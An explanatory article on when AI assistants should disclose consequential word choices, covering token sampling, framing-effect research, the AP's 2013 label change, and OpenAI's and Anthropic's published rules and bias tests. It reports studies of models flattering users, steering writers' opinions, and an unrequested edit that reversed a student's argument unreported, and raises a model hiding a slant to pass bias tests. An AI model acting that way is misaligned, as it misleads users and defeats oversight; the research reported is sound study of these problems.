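# When an AI assistant should tell users about its choice of words

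## What it means to disclose a choice of words

In word-choice disclosure, an AI assistant tells the user that a word or phrase it used had alternatives that matter. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. An assistant could word almost any sentence differently, and usually nobody would mind. Sometimes, though, a word carries a judgement that the user didn't ask for and may not notice.

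Suppose a user asks how many people live in the United States without legal permission, and the assistant answers, "About 14 million undocumented immigrants lived in the United States in 2023." To disclose its choice of words, the assistant could add, "The researchers who made this estimate say 'unauthorized immigrants', and other people say 'illegal immigrants'. The number covers the same people under each name." This tells the user that the label was one of several, so the user can discount it or use another, but it adds no information about migration.

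The figure of 14 million comes from Pew Research Center's *U.S. Unauthorized Immigrant Population Reached a Record 14 Million in 2023* (2025), and journalists reported it under different labels. Schneider (2025), in *Illegal immigration hit record of 14 million in 2023, Pew report finds*, wrote for the Associated Press about people "in the United States illegally". Choi, in *The US undocumented immigrant population reached a record in 2023*, wrote for CNN about the "undocumented" population. Anyone who read only the headline and first sentence of one of these three pieces saw the number with a single label.

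Labels like these are consequential wording, meaning that replacing them with a factually equivalent alternative would change what a reader believes, feels or does. According to Pew Research Center, "unauthorized immigrants", "undocumented immigrants", "illegal immigrants" and "illegal aliens" all mean the same thing. But the 14 million includes about 6 million people with some protection from deportation, among them 2.6 million asylum applicants. Someone who refuses to call an asylum applicant illegal does so because they think the word is false of that person, not because of its tone. So the labels are factually equivalent in the sense that they refer to the same people and don't change the count. People fight over them because they imply different things about those people.

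### How a model arrives at a word

Language models work in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

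p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. A separate routine, the decoder, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The computation then runs again for the next token.

In this example, the numbers are invented and each word counts as a single token. The assistant has written "About 14 million", and at temperature 1 the probabilities for the next word are 0.62 for "undocumented", 0.21 for "unauthorized", 0.09 for "illegal" and 0.08 for everything else. The decoder in effect picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.62 gives "undocumented", one from 0.62 to 0.83 gives "unauthorized", and the other options have their own ranges above that. The reader sees only the chosen word, without the alternatives or their probabilities.

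Asking again in a fresh conversation may produce a different word. Researchers run the same prompt many times, which they call resampling, to see which wordings the model produces and how often. A few tries won't show much. Even if every run began with "About 14 million", a user who asked ten times would have a 39% chance (0.91 to the tenth power) of never seeing "illegal", and hardly any user asks that many times. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond One Output* that people typically see one sample from a broad distribution. They cite work by Swoopes and colleagues in which a single response fostered undue trust, while several responses helped people understand that the model is probabilistic.

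The decoder's settings also affect which word appears, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual ones. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely words. At 0.5, "undocumented" rises to about 0.87 and "illegal" falls to about 0.02 (treating the leftover 0.08 as one word). Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the set contains only "undocumented" and "unauthorized", so "illegal" cannot appear. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so every user gets "undocumented". The model and its scores are the same in all these cases, so what the assistant "could have written" depends partly on a setting that somebody picked.

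Real distributions can be flatter than the invented one. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool that shows the probabilities behind each token. Berry put one question about an Italo Calvino essay to two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The 26th token in Gemini's output had a probability of 11.76%, and the 26th in GPT-4o's had 49.27%. So a word on the screen may be one that the model would produce at that point less than one time in eight.

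Choosing a label involves more than picking one of a few rival words for a single slot. The AP's phrasing doesn't fit in the slot after "About 14 million" because it puts "people" first and "illegally" at the end. Earlier tokens also rule out some alternatives before the model reaches a label.

Also, most tokens don't matter much. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 100 multiple-choice questions. At each token or sentence of a model's reasoning, they had the model continue 200 times from every reasonably probable next token and recorded the final answers. The mix of answers barely changed over long stretches, then shifted sharply at a few "forking points", sometimes after a single token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, found forks at tokens as ordinary as a space. Both papers track the model's answer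 and not a reader's reaction, so they suggest only by analogy that few words are worth disclosing and that those words may be hard to spot by eye.

Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, using the same token-by-token process. That text can include explicit deliberation about wording, as in this invented example: "The source has 'unauthorized'. The user gave no label. Newspapers often use 'undocumented', so go with that." Often it includes none. The reasoning may be all about which year's estimate to use, and the label then appears in the answer without any discussion. There seems to be no published count of how often each happens. Human writers do much the same. Menzner and Leidner (2026) observe in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* that loaded words become so familiar in daily language that people use them without a second thought, and give "minister of defense"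 as an example.

### Three senses of "alternative"

When an assistant tells a user that there were alternatives to "undocumented", it could mean words the model could have produced, words the model weighed in its reasoning, or words in public use. These meanings are easy to confuse. Berry, for instance, writes of the alternatives "the model considered" at each position, but the tool shows only that those tokens had some probability. A probability of 0.21 for "unauthorized" indicates how often resampling would produce that word, but it is not evidence that the model compared the two words.

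A word can also have many alternatives in the language but almost none in a model's distribution. Reif and colleagues asked a model many times for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, and most of the figures were named Elara, though many other names were available. A model could likewise put 0.99 on "undocumented", and people would still argue about the word as much as before. Conversely, a model might be equally likely to write "about" or "roughly" before "14 million", but users don't need to be told about that choice.

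### What each kind of disclosure claims

A usage note discloses a fact about the world, that other people or groups publicly use a different word for the same thing. A stated reason explains why the assistant used the word it did. A process claim describes the assistant's own working. "I considered 'unauthorized'" is true only if the assistant weighed that word in its reasoning, while "I might have written 'unauthorized'" is true only if the model could have produced it.

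Human institutions often publish the first two. Pew Research Center's report includes a usage note listing four terms with one meaning, and gives the reason that "unauthorized" is standard among many academic researchers and policy analysts. The AP did something similar in 2013, when it changed its stylebook, the manual on word choice for its journalists. In *'Illegal immigrant' no more*, Colford reported the explanation given by Kathleen Carroll, the executive editor. The AP had been dropping labels for people elsewhere (it preferred "diagnosed with schizophrenia" to "schizophrenic") and wanted to be consistent. It had already rejected "undocumented" as imprecise, since a person may have many documents and lack only those for legal residence. Carroll was describing discussions that had taken place, and one could ask the people who were there about them.

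With an assistant, there may have been no discussion of the wording. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the reasoning might have dealt only with which year's estimate to use. Asked about its wording, the assistant writes: "Pew's term is 'unauthorized'. I considered it, but chose 'undocumented' because it is more precise." The first sentence is a usage note, and it's true. The only support for the claim about process is a probability of 0.21, and if "considered" means written deliberation, the claim is false. The stated reason is harder to judge. Perhaps something to do with precision did raise the score of "undocumented", or perhaps the word was just common in the training text. The AP's complaint about "undocumented" bears on whether precision is a good reason to use the word, but even a good reason may not be why the assistant used it.

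Stated reasons and process claims differ from usage notes because they are claims about the model, so they can be false even when the usage note next to them is true. One has to measure how often models get such claims right.

Usage notes can be wrong too, but a reader can catch the error. For example, Menzner and Leidner write that the AP replaced "illegal immigrant" with alternatives like "undocumented immigrant", but the stylebook entry that Colford reproduces allows "undocumented" only in direct quotations. A reader can check this in a minute without access to anyone's mind or a model's weights.

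### Where wording is consequential

Contested labels, like those in the opening exchange or "estate tax" and "death tax", are the most visible word choices. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress used far more than Republicans, and 1,000 that Republicans used far more than Democrats. "Illegal immigrants" was among the Republican phrases. All the chatbots tested, now several generations old, wrote closer to Democratic usage. Rozado also suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English. If so, part of the tilt may have had little to do with politics.

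An assistant can frame a fact as a gain or a loss without using disputed words. For example, "90% of patients survive this operation" and "10% of patients die" are factually equivalent if they describe the same patients over the same period.

Words for probability are imprecise. An assistant that estimates a 30% chance of a particular side effect from a drug could call it "unlikely", "possible" or "a real risk". All three are defensible, but they can lead users to different decisions.

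Translation gaps arise where one language requires a choice that another leaves open. Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she". If a model translates a Finnish sentence that calls a surgeon *hän* and writes "he", English readers will take the surgeon to be a man, which the original doesn't specify. "He" and "she" differ in meaning, but they fit the original equally well, which is as close to equivalence as translation gets.

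An assistant also chooses words when it writes text in the user's name. If a tenant asks for a letter to their landlord about a broken boiler, the assistant might write "I demand" where it could have written "I request". The landlord will take the word as the tenant's own, so any disclosure should go to the tenant before they send the letter.

### Neighbouring behaviours

Disclosing a choice of words is easy to confuse with several other kinds of statement that assistants already make about their answers. For example, "I am an AI" identifies the source of the text. It would be just as true if the assistant had written "illegal", so users learn nothing about the label from it.

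Hedging about facts indicates how far to trust the content. The Pew figure is for 2023, and The Gilmer Mirror's *Undocumented immigration population reached as high as 15.8M, report finds* (2026) gives newer estimates of 14.6 million to 15.8 million for mid-2024. An assistant that adds this range is hedging or updating the number. Resolving the uncertainty about the number would not settle the dispute over the label, or vice versa.

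A clarifying question comes before the wording exists, while a disclosure comes after the assistant has chosen it. If a tenant wants a letter to a landlord, the assistant could ask how firm the tenant wants to sound and wait for an answer before writing. Or it could write the letter with "demand" and add that the word is stronger than "request" and easy to change. The tenant then has a letter even without replying, but it says "demand" unless they change it.

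## How far wording changes what readers conclude, and whether a warning helps

Telling a tenant that "demand" is stronger than "request" is useful only if the landlord would react differently to the two words. In psychology, a framing effect is a change in judgement that comes from presenting the same facts in different words. The best-known example concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. One response would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) described the sure option to some people as saving 200 and to others as letting 400 die. People tend to choose the sure option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths, as Chandramouli and Gernand recount in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026).

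Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing studies found a reliable effect, though its size depended on how each task was set up. An assistant therefore can't use a single number from this literature to predict how much "10% die" will sway a particular patient. The disease problem also involves a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, whereas a patient who reads "90% survive" or "10% die" is judging one operation described favorably or unfavorably. Psychologists call this attribute framing and study it separately.

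### What happened when the AP dropped a label

An experiment like this shows people a paragraph and asks for an answer straight away. The effect of reading political labels for years is harder to study, because newspapers choose words that suit their readers. If readers of a newspaper that prints "illegal immigrant" want a tougher border, the phrase may not have influenced their view at all.

The AP's decision to drop "illegal immigrant" in April 2013 offered a way around this. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the fact that some newspapers rely on AP copy much more than others, and often print it almost unchanged. If the phrase matters, opinion should shift most where local papers take the most from the AP. In an earlier working paper, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, Djourelova found that articles with "illegal immigrant" fell by 28% in outlets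 that rely on the AP, relative to other outlets.

She then compared opinion before and after the ban, using a large election survey with 192,072 respondents in 2,143 counties. The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) reports that after the ban, support for more border security was 0.8 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of reliance on AP copy. That shift is small compared with the average of 55% of respondents who wanted more border security, and it is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

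Several checks in the paper's *Online Appendix* (2023) suggest that the phrase was responsible. Opinion in AP-reliant counties had not been diverging from opinion elsewhere before 2013, and the shift becomes clear in the 2014 survey. Views on abortion, gay marriage and seven other subjects didn't change, and neither did votes. Reliance on Reuters, a rival newswire that kept the phrase for longer, had no such effect. The shift was larger among moderates and in places with few immigrants, where people presumably had less other information to rely on.

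In the appendix, Djourelova also tested whether opinion in a county rose and fell with its newspapers' use of the phrase, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national changes from year to year. It didn't. Newspapers' own word choices are noisy and may follow their readers' views, which is a good reason to study the ban instead, but this result means the finding depends heavily on the ban.

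According to the American Economic Association, the phrase "illegal immigrants" disappeared after the ban largely because AP writers stopped referring directly to legal status. A reader who sees "immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants" therefore loses a fact as well as a connotation.

Survey experiments can tell these changes apart. Djourelova's appendix collects six studies in which researchers showed people different labels and then asked about immigrants or immigration policy. It converts the results to a common scale, as a percentage of the average answer under the harsher label. The main comparisons were these:

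| Milder label | Harsher label | Negative views or support for restriction under the milder label |
|---|---|---|
| "undocumented workers" | "illegal aliens" | 10.6% lower |
| "undocumented immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | 9.1% lower, 8.1% lower and no effect, in three experiments |
| "undocumented" or "unauthorized" | "illegal" | no effect |
| "opportunity to become citizen" | "amnesty" | 17.8% lower |
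| "immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | 29.1% lower |

Swapping "undocumented" for "illegal" changed answers by roughly a tenth at most, and in two of five experiments it had no effect. In one comparison, contrary to expectation, people who read either "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented immigrant" gave answers 12.7% more negative than people who read "illegal alien".

The biggest effect came from leaving out legal status. Another experiment tested the same omission for Latino immigrants and found a difference of only 6.3%, so the 29.1% may be too high. Still, an assistant that shortens a source's "unauthorized immigrants" to "immigrants" may well influence its reader more than one that picks the "wrong" adjective, so it would be odd to disclose the choice of adjective but not the omission.

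### Framing that the model adds

When an assistant summarizes a document or edits a draft, researchers can compare its wording with the original. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

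Most of these changes were mild. In the news interviews, nearly all were into or out of "neutral", and fewer than 1% of summaries turned a negative text positive or the reverse. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the summaries sounded less enthusiastic about products than the buyers had. The models were small or already dated (GPT-3.5 was one), and a labelling model can be inconsistent on texts near the border between neutral and positive. Alessa and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that a change of sentiment affects the reader.

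In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots affect people's own arguments by asking 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of the participants a chatbot to use however they liked. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the text. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

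The same researchers avoided this problem by using 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision, and the researchers asked three models to revise the same drafts. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

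One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. This goes well beyond a choice between equivalent words. A student who asked for a grammar check would have little reason to look for such a change, and the assistant could disclose it only if it could tell that it had made one.

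### Framing that the user brings

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched pairs of questions on ten contentious political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each pair asked the same policy question in different vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and each answer leaned toward the side whose vocabulary the question used. The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models.

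Gain and loss wording has a similar effect on advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which someone has to decide whether to go ahead with something, such as a treatment or an investment. One version of a prompt would give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and another a 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed in 32.4% of cases.

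That figure mostly reflects changes to or from "uncertain", since the models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change, accounting for 1,301 of the 2,153, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Even so, a patient who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be advised against a treatment when asking about a 60% chance of success would have led to the answer "it depends". Three people also rated a sample of the replies without knowing which wording the model had been given. They found that the replies to loss wording presented more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and pushed harder for a particular decision.

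Chandramouli and Gernand gave the disease problem and three others built on the same pattern to six models that answer directly or had been set to do so. Loss wording cut the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which conversational models were sensitive to framing but reasoning models were not. Written reasoning may not solve the problem, though. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before they answer, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues they changed their advice in about a third of cases.

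These shifts can happen without the model comparing two wordings, because it computes the probability of each next token from text that includes the question. In the invented example from the previous section, "illegal" had a probability of 0.09. If the user had asked "How many illegal immigrants live in the United States?", the word's probability in the reply might have been 0.6, even if the model's reasoning never discussed the label.

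It is less clear why an answer's stance changes with its vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that a model may learn each term's political associations from its training text, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, an assistant can adopt a loaded word from the user, or from a document it is summarizing, without considering whether to use it.

This complicates disclosure. A user who typed "illegal" and got "illegal" back already knows which word they used, but might want to know that "undocumented" would have produced a different answer. A usage note about the two labels doesn't cover that. Somebody has to run the question again with the other word to find out.

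### Whether a general warning helps

If wording influences people, telling them so might weaken the effect. The experiments that come closest to testing this used writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

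In 2026 Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested the idea again with other topics and added warnings. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Roughly three-quarters of the people given AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

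The warnings made no difference. Science News compares the warning it describes to the notice under many chatbots that they can make mistakes. Naaman describes a more direct warning in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers told people before or after the task that "the AI is going to be (or was) biased", but "nothing helped".

This applies to word choice only by analogy, because the suggestions contained arguments. One of them completed a participant's sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who finds that convincing has no reason to drop it on learning that the source is biased, since a biased source can still make a good point. The word "undocumented" contains no argument, so a reader can discount it without rejecting one. That might make a warning about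 words more effective, or the warning might be less effective because there is so little to notice.

A larger body of work concerns sycophancy, assistants' tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people read or received an AI's response to a conflict with another person. Sycophantic responses made people less willing to repair the relationship.

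Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a label would help. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, over eight turns, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group had no banner, and another read that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. The remaining groups read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these banners added a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

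The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two that mentioned sycophancy made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither of these two reliably changed how right people felt about their own behaviour or how willing they were to apologize and make amends.

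The paper's title is a little stronger than its data justify. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations, and that they would call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit of that size. The two explicit labels reduced how right people felt by 0.08 and 0.09, but the 95% confidence intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a modest benefit is still possible. These estimates are also not much smaller than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, which did count as a real effect. For willingness to make amends, the data rule out a benefit of 0.15 from the longer label but not from the shorter one. These results suggest that general warnings do little and that nobody should rely on them.

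Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning may affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery affects feelings, such as the sense of being understood, which the labels left unchanged. They also suggest that readers may take a broad warning to be about other people, since most people accept that bias exists but doubt that it affects them. The first explanation seems unlikely to apply to an adjective in an answer about population statistics. The second could easily apply, because a warning that "this assistant's wording may be slanted" gives readers no reason to think that the sentence in front of them is affected.

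Research on propaganda shows the same difficulty. In one approach, called inoculation, people see weakened examples of a manipulative technique together with a rebuttal. Menzner and Leidner review this work and report that its strongest effects are on recognizing a technique, which is correlated with resisting it but doesn't guarantee resistance. The benefits also fade unless people get reminders. If an intervention looks political, people may see it as manipulation and shift their views in the opposite direction. A usage note that assigns "undocumented" to Democrats and "illegal" to Republicans runs that risk, so naming the organizations that use each term may be safer.

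### Showing the other wording

A reader who is told only that an assistant may be biased still has to find the slanted word, guess which way it leans, and decide how far to correct for it. A disclosure that gives the other label identifies the word and shows which way it leans. The reader can then put the other label, such as "illegal immigrants", into the sentence and check whether their reaction changes.

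The experiments on writing assistants and sycophancy tested only general warnings about what a chatbot may do. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models' undisclosed opinions steer their advice, cites the sycophancy experiment for the claim that disclosure "will not neutralize the pull". That claim goes further than the result, because the experiment did not test telling users what the chatbot had just done.

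Specific messages may help more than general ones. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers' warning labels, which address particular claims, reduced both belief in false content and sharing of it. But a slanted word often can't be corrected the way a false claim can. Menzner and Leidner add that people who learn the correct facts can still move toward believing a falsehood they encounter repeatedly.

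The closest test of showing readers the alternative wording used language models as the readers. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the probabilities in their prompts in a standard form that gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure. In repeated runs, the share of cases in which gain and loss wording led to different advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. But a language model is a poor stand-in for a patient, and these models had both figures before they gave any advice. A user who sees a disclosure at the end of an answer may already have made up their mind.

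Chandramouli and Gernand's results are more mixed. Before choosing, the models they tested could open up to four of seven cards with more details about the options. The card on benefits described outcomes as lives or money saved, and the card on the worst case described them as losses, so a model that opened both saw both wordings. GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 percentage points with no cards to 4 points with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. The cards also added new facts, most of which counted against the gamble, so even GPT-4.1's improvement may be partly due to those facts rather than the second wording.

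They also ran the task with 198 students, who could open the same cards one at a time. When students opened at most one card before deciding, the rate at which they chose the safe option differed by 19 percentage points between the gain and loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. This is suggestive at best, because the students chose how much to read, and those who opened more cards may have been more careful to begin with. The students also saw the gain scenarios first, and each topic came in only one wording.

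If showing the alternative does help people, it will probably help more with numbers than with labels. A reader who sees both "90% survive" and "10% die" can tell that the two figures describe the same outcome. But someone shown both "undocumented" and "illegal" still has to decide what to call the people concerned, and may just choose the word they already preferred.

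## Transparency rules and the user's autonomy

A reader who sees both labels and keeps the one they already preferred has at least learned that there was a choice. Whether an assistant owes its users that information depends partly on what its developer has promised. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish rules on how their models should treat people's opinions, and a few of those rules cover word choice.

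### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of rules and worked examples for the company's models. When a sensitive topic calls for an objective answer, the assistant should "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". OpenAI doesn't define "subjective terms". In one example, a user asks what a jirga is. The approved answer describes a traditional council of elders, and the rejected one describes a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace. OpenAI criticizes the rejected answer as judgmental, but the remark about courts would be enough to justify that criticism, so the example doesn't show whether "tribal" would be a fault by itself.

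The assistant must also never steer users toward an agenda of its own, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as steering. OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

These rules differ in strength. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank the levels of authority, from strongest to weakest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. The rule on objectivity has user-level authority, so both users and businesses that build products on the model can switch it off. In one worked example, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it does so without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI concedes that the person asking may not know about the instruction.

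This version of the rules dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's release notes, the December 2025 update added principles for teenagers, and the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false premises. Apart from unspecified small edits, the notes list no change that concerns disclosing word choice.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) has a more direct rule on vocabulary: Claude should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". The rule covers Anthropic's own platforms, and businesses that use the model elsewhere can set their own. Anthropic applies the rule through a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit a list of character traits, one of which is answering so that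 nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model could do that either by having no slant or by hiding one.

### Choosing a neutral word and disclosing the choice

Choosing a neutral word is separate from telling readers about the choice. A newspaper that prints "unauthorized immigrants" without comment has tried to be neutral but has disclosed nothing. A columnist who writes "illegal aliens" and adds that many people object to the term has disclosed the choice, though the term isn't neutral. Pew Research Center does both in its report, which uses "unauthorized" and lists the other terms.

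Sometimes a neutral word makes disclosure unnecessary. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks which questions to put to their nurse before a procedure. The assistant can write "You should ask your nurse" but not "You should ask her", because the user never gave the nurse's sex. An assistant that repeats the noun has nothing to disclose. But a translator can't easily repeat "the surgeon" through ten pages of a Finnish novel, and people who argue about immigration don't agree on which label is neutral. Anthropic's "where possible" leaves room for cases like these, but its post doesn't cover what Claude should do in them, where one option would be to add a usage note.

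None of these published rules requires the assistant to disclose consequential wording, though several come close. OpenAI's rule against lying by omission says the assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Learning that other people say "illegal" doesn't change anyone's understanding of how many immigrants there are, and a model that produced "undocumented" without considering other words hasn't deliberately withheld the alternative. The rule would therefore apply to an assistant that chose a word to sway the user and didn't say so, but not to one that used the same word out of habit.

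The best textual case for a duty to disclose comes from a neighbouring sentence, where OpenAI asks the assistant to be open about what it knows and does, especially when users might find it "surprising or consequential". If choosing a word is an action, this covers consequential wording almost by definition. But OpenAI goes on to discuss side effects of the assistant's advice and actions, and doesn't mention vocabulary.

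The assistant should communicate uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does. This rule fits word choice poorly, because the assistant can be sure of every fact about a group of people and still have no uncontested name for them. The rule on stating assumptions fits better. Asked about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume the user means the city in New York and invite a correction, because asking first would waste the user's time. It could similarly tell a tenant that it assumed a firm tone for their letter. OpenAI also wants a direct answer to include, when appropriate, a rationale and the "relevant alternatives considered". Applied to word choice, that phrase would encourage the assistant to make claims about how it chose its words, whether or not they were true. But OpenAI's example, an estimate of the number of piano tuners in Chicago, lists only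 the assumptions behind the number. Both of these are guidelines, the weakest kind of rule.

The rules come closest to requiring disclosure when an assistant edits a text. It shouldn't change anything the user didn't ask it to change. In one example, a user in a chat asks for type annotations in some code, and the approved reply reports that the assistant also changed a 0 to 0.0. By that standard, Claude Haiku should have left the student's comparison of perks and cons alone, or at least reported that its grammar check had reversed the comparison. But if a business asks for output that goes straight into another program, OpenAI wants the assistant to add no comments, so it wouldn't report the change.

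Two of the approved answers in the *Model Spec* contain usage notes that no rule requires. One mentions the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre, also known as the June Fourth Incident". In the other, a user in the United States asks whether Black lives matter and then whether all lives matter. The assistant says yes both times and adds that people who rejected the premise of "Black lives matter" have used the phrase "all lives matter". When someone asks the same thing in Korean without that context, OpenAI considers the note clutter and wants it left out.

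OpenAI's confidentiality rules can also forbid a disclosure. In one example, the model's instructions ban the word "delve" and mark the ban as strictly confidential. If a user asks whether the instructions include that word, the assistant should decline to answer. If the ban weren't marked confidential, it should admit that it can't use the word. A business could likewise ban "illegal immigrant" and have its assistant refuse to discuss the ban. OpenAI also treats a model's hidden reasoning as potentially privileged, so an assistant that considered "unauthorized" there might not be free to tell the user. A usage note avoids both problems because it describes only what other people say.

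Published rules are also only targets, and models may not meet them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes a chain of command in which its models should follow the *Model Spec* along with instructions from the company, businesses and users. *SpecEval* (2025), which audited 16 models using other models as judges, gave GPT-4.1 an average adherence score of 79% and a lower score on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, so these scores describe an older generation.

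### What the companies' bias tests miss

Both companies also measure political bias, but neither test gives a model credit for disclosing its wording. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics in American politics and culture. Each topic has five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". A grader, meaning a model that scores another model's outputs, then rates each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

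- dismissing the user's viewpoint as illegitimate ("user invalidation")
- mirroring and amplifying the user's slant ("user escalation")
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst average was 0.138. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. OpenAI estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

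That last figure is weak evidence about labels. The answer "About 14 million undocumented immigrants" doesn't dismiss anyone, amplify anything, offer an opinion as the model's own or refuse anything. A strict grader might call the label one-sided coverage, but the definition concerns which perspectives an answer includes. The score also applies to one response at a time, so a model could write "undocumented" in every one of a thousand answers without any single answer looking odd.

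Disclosing a word choice may even lower a model's score. OpenAI's example of user invalidation is putting the user's phrasing in scare quotes, which signal distance or doubt. But a disclosure has to mention words, and writers normally put those in quotation marks too. If a user asks about illegal immigrants and the assistant replies, "What you call 'illegal immigrants' are more neutrally called 'undocumented'", it should lose points, because it treats the user's word as biased and its own as the standard. The reply "Pew says 'unauthorized'; others say 'illegal' or 'undocumented'" doesn't treat any of the terms that way. A careful grader would distinguish the two replies, but OpenAI hasn't reported whether its grader does.

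This matters more if the test influences training, and OpenAI writes that it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models. None of the five categories penalizes an assistant for failing to disclose a loaded word. If the grader sometimes misread an honest usage note as contempt, a model trained on its scores would learn to omit such notes. The model could also lose points whichever label it used, since repeating "illegal" could count as escalation and replacing it could count as invalidation.

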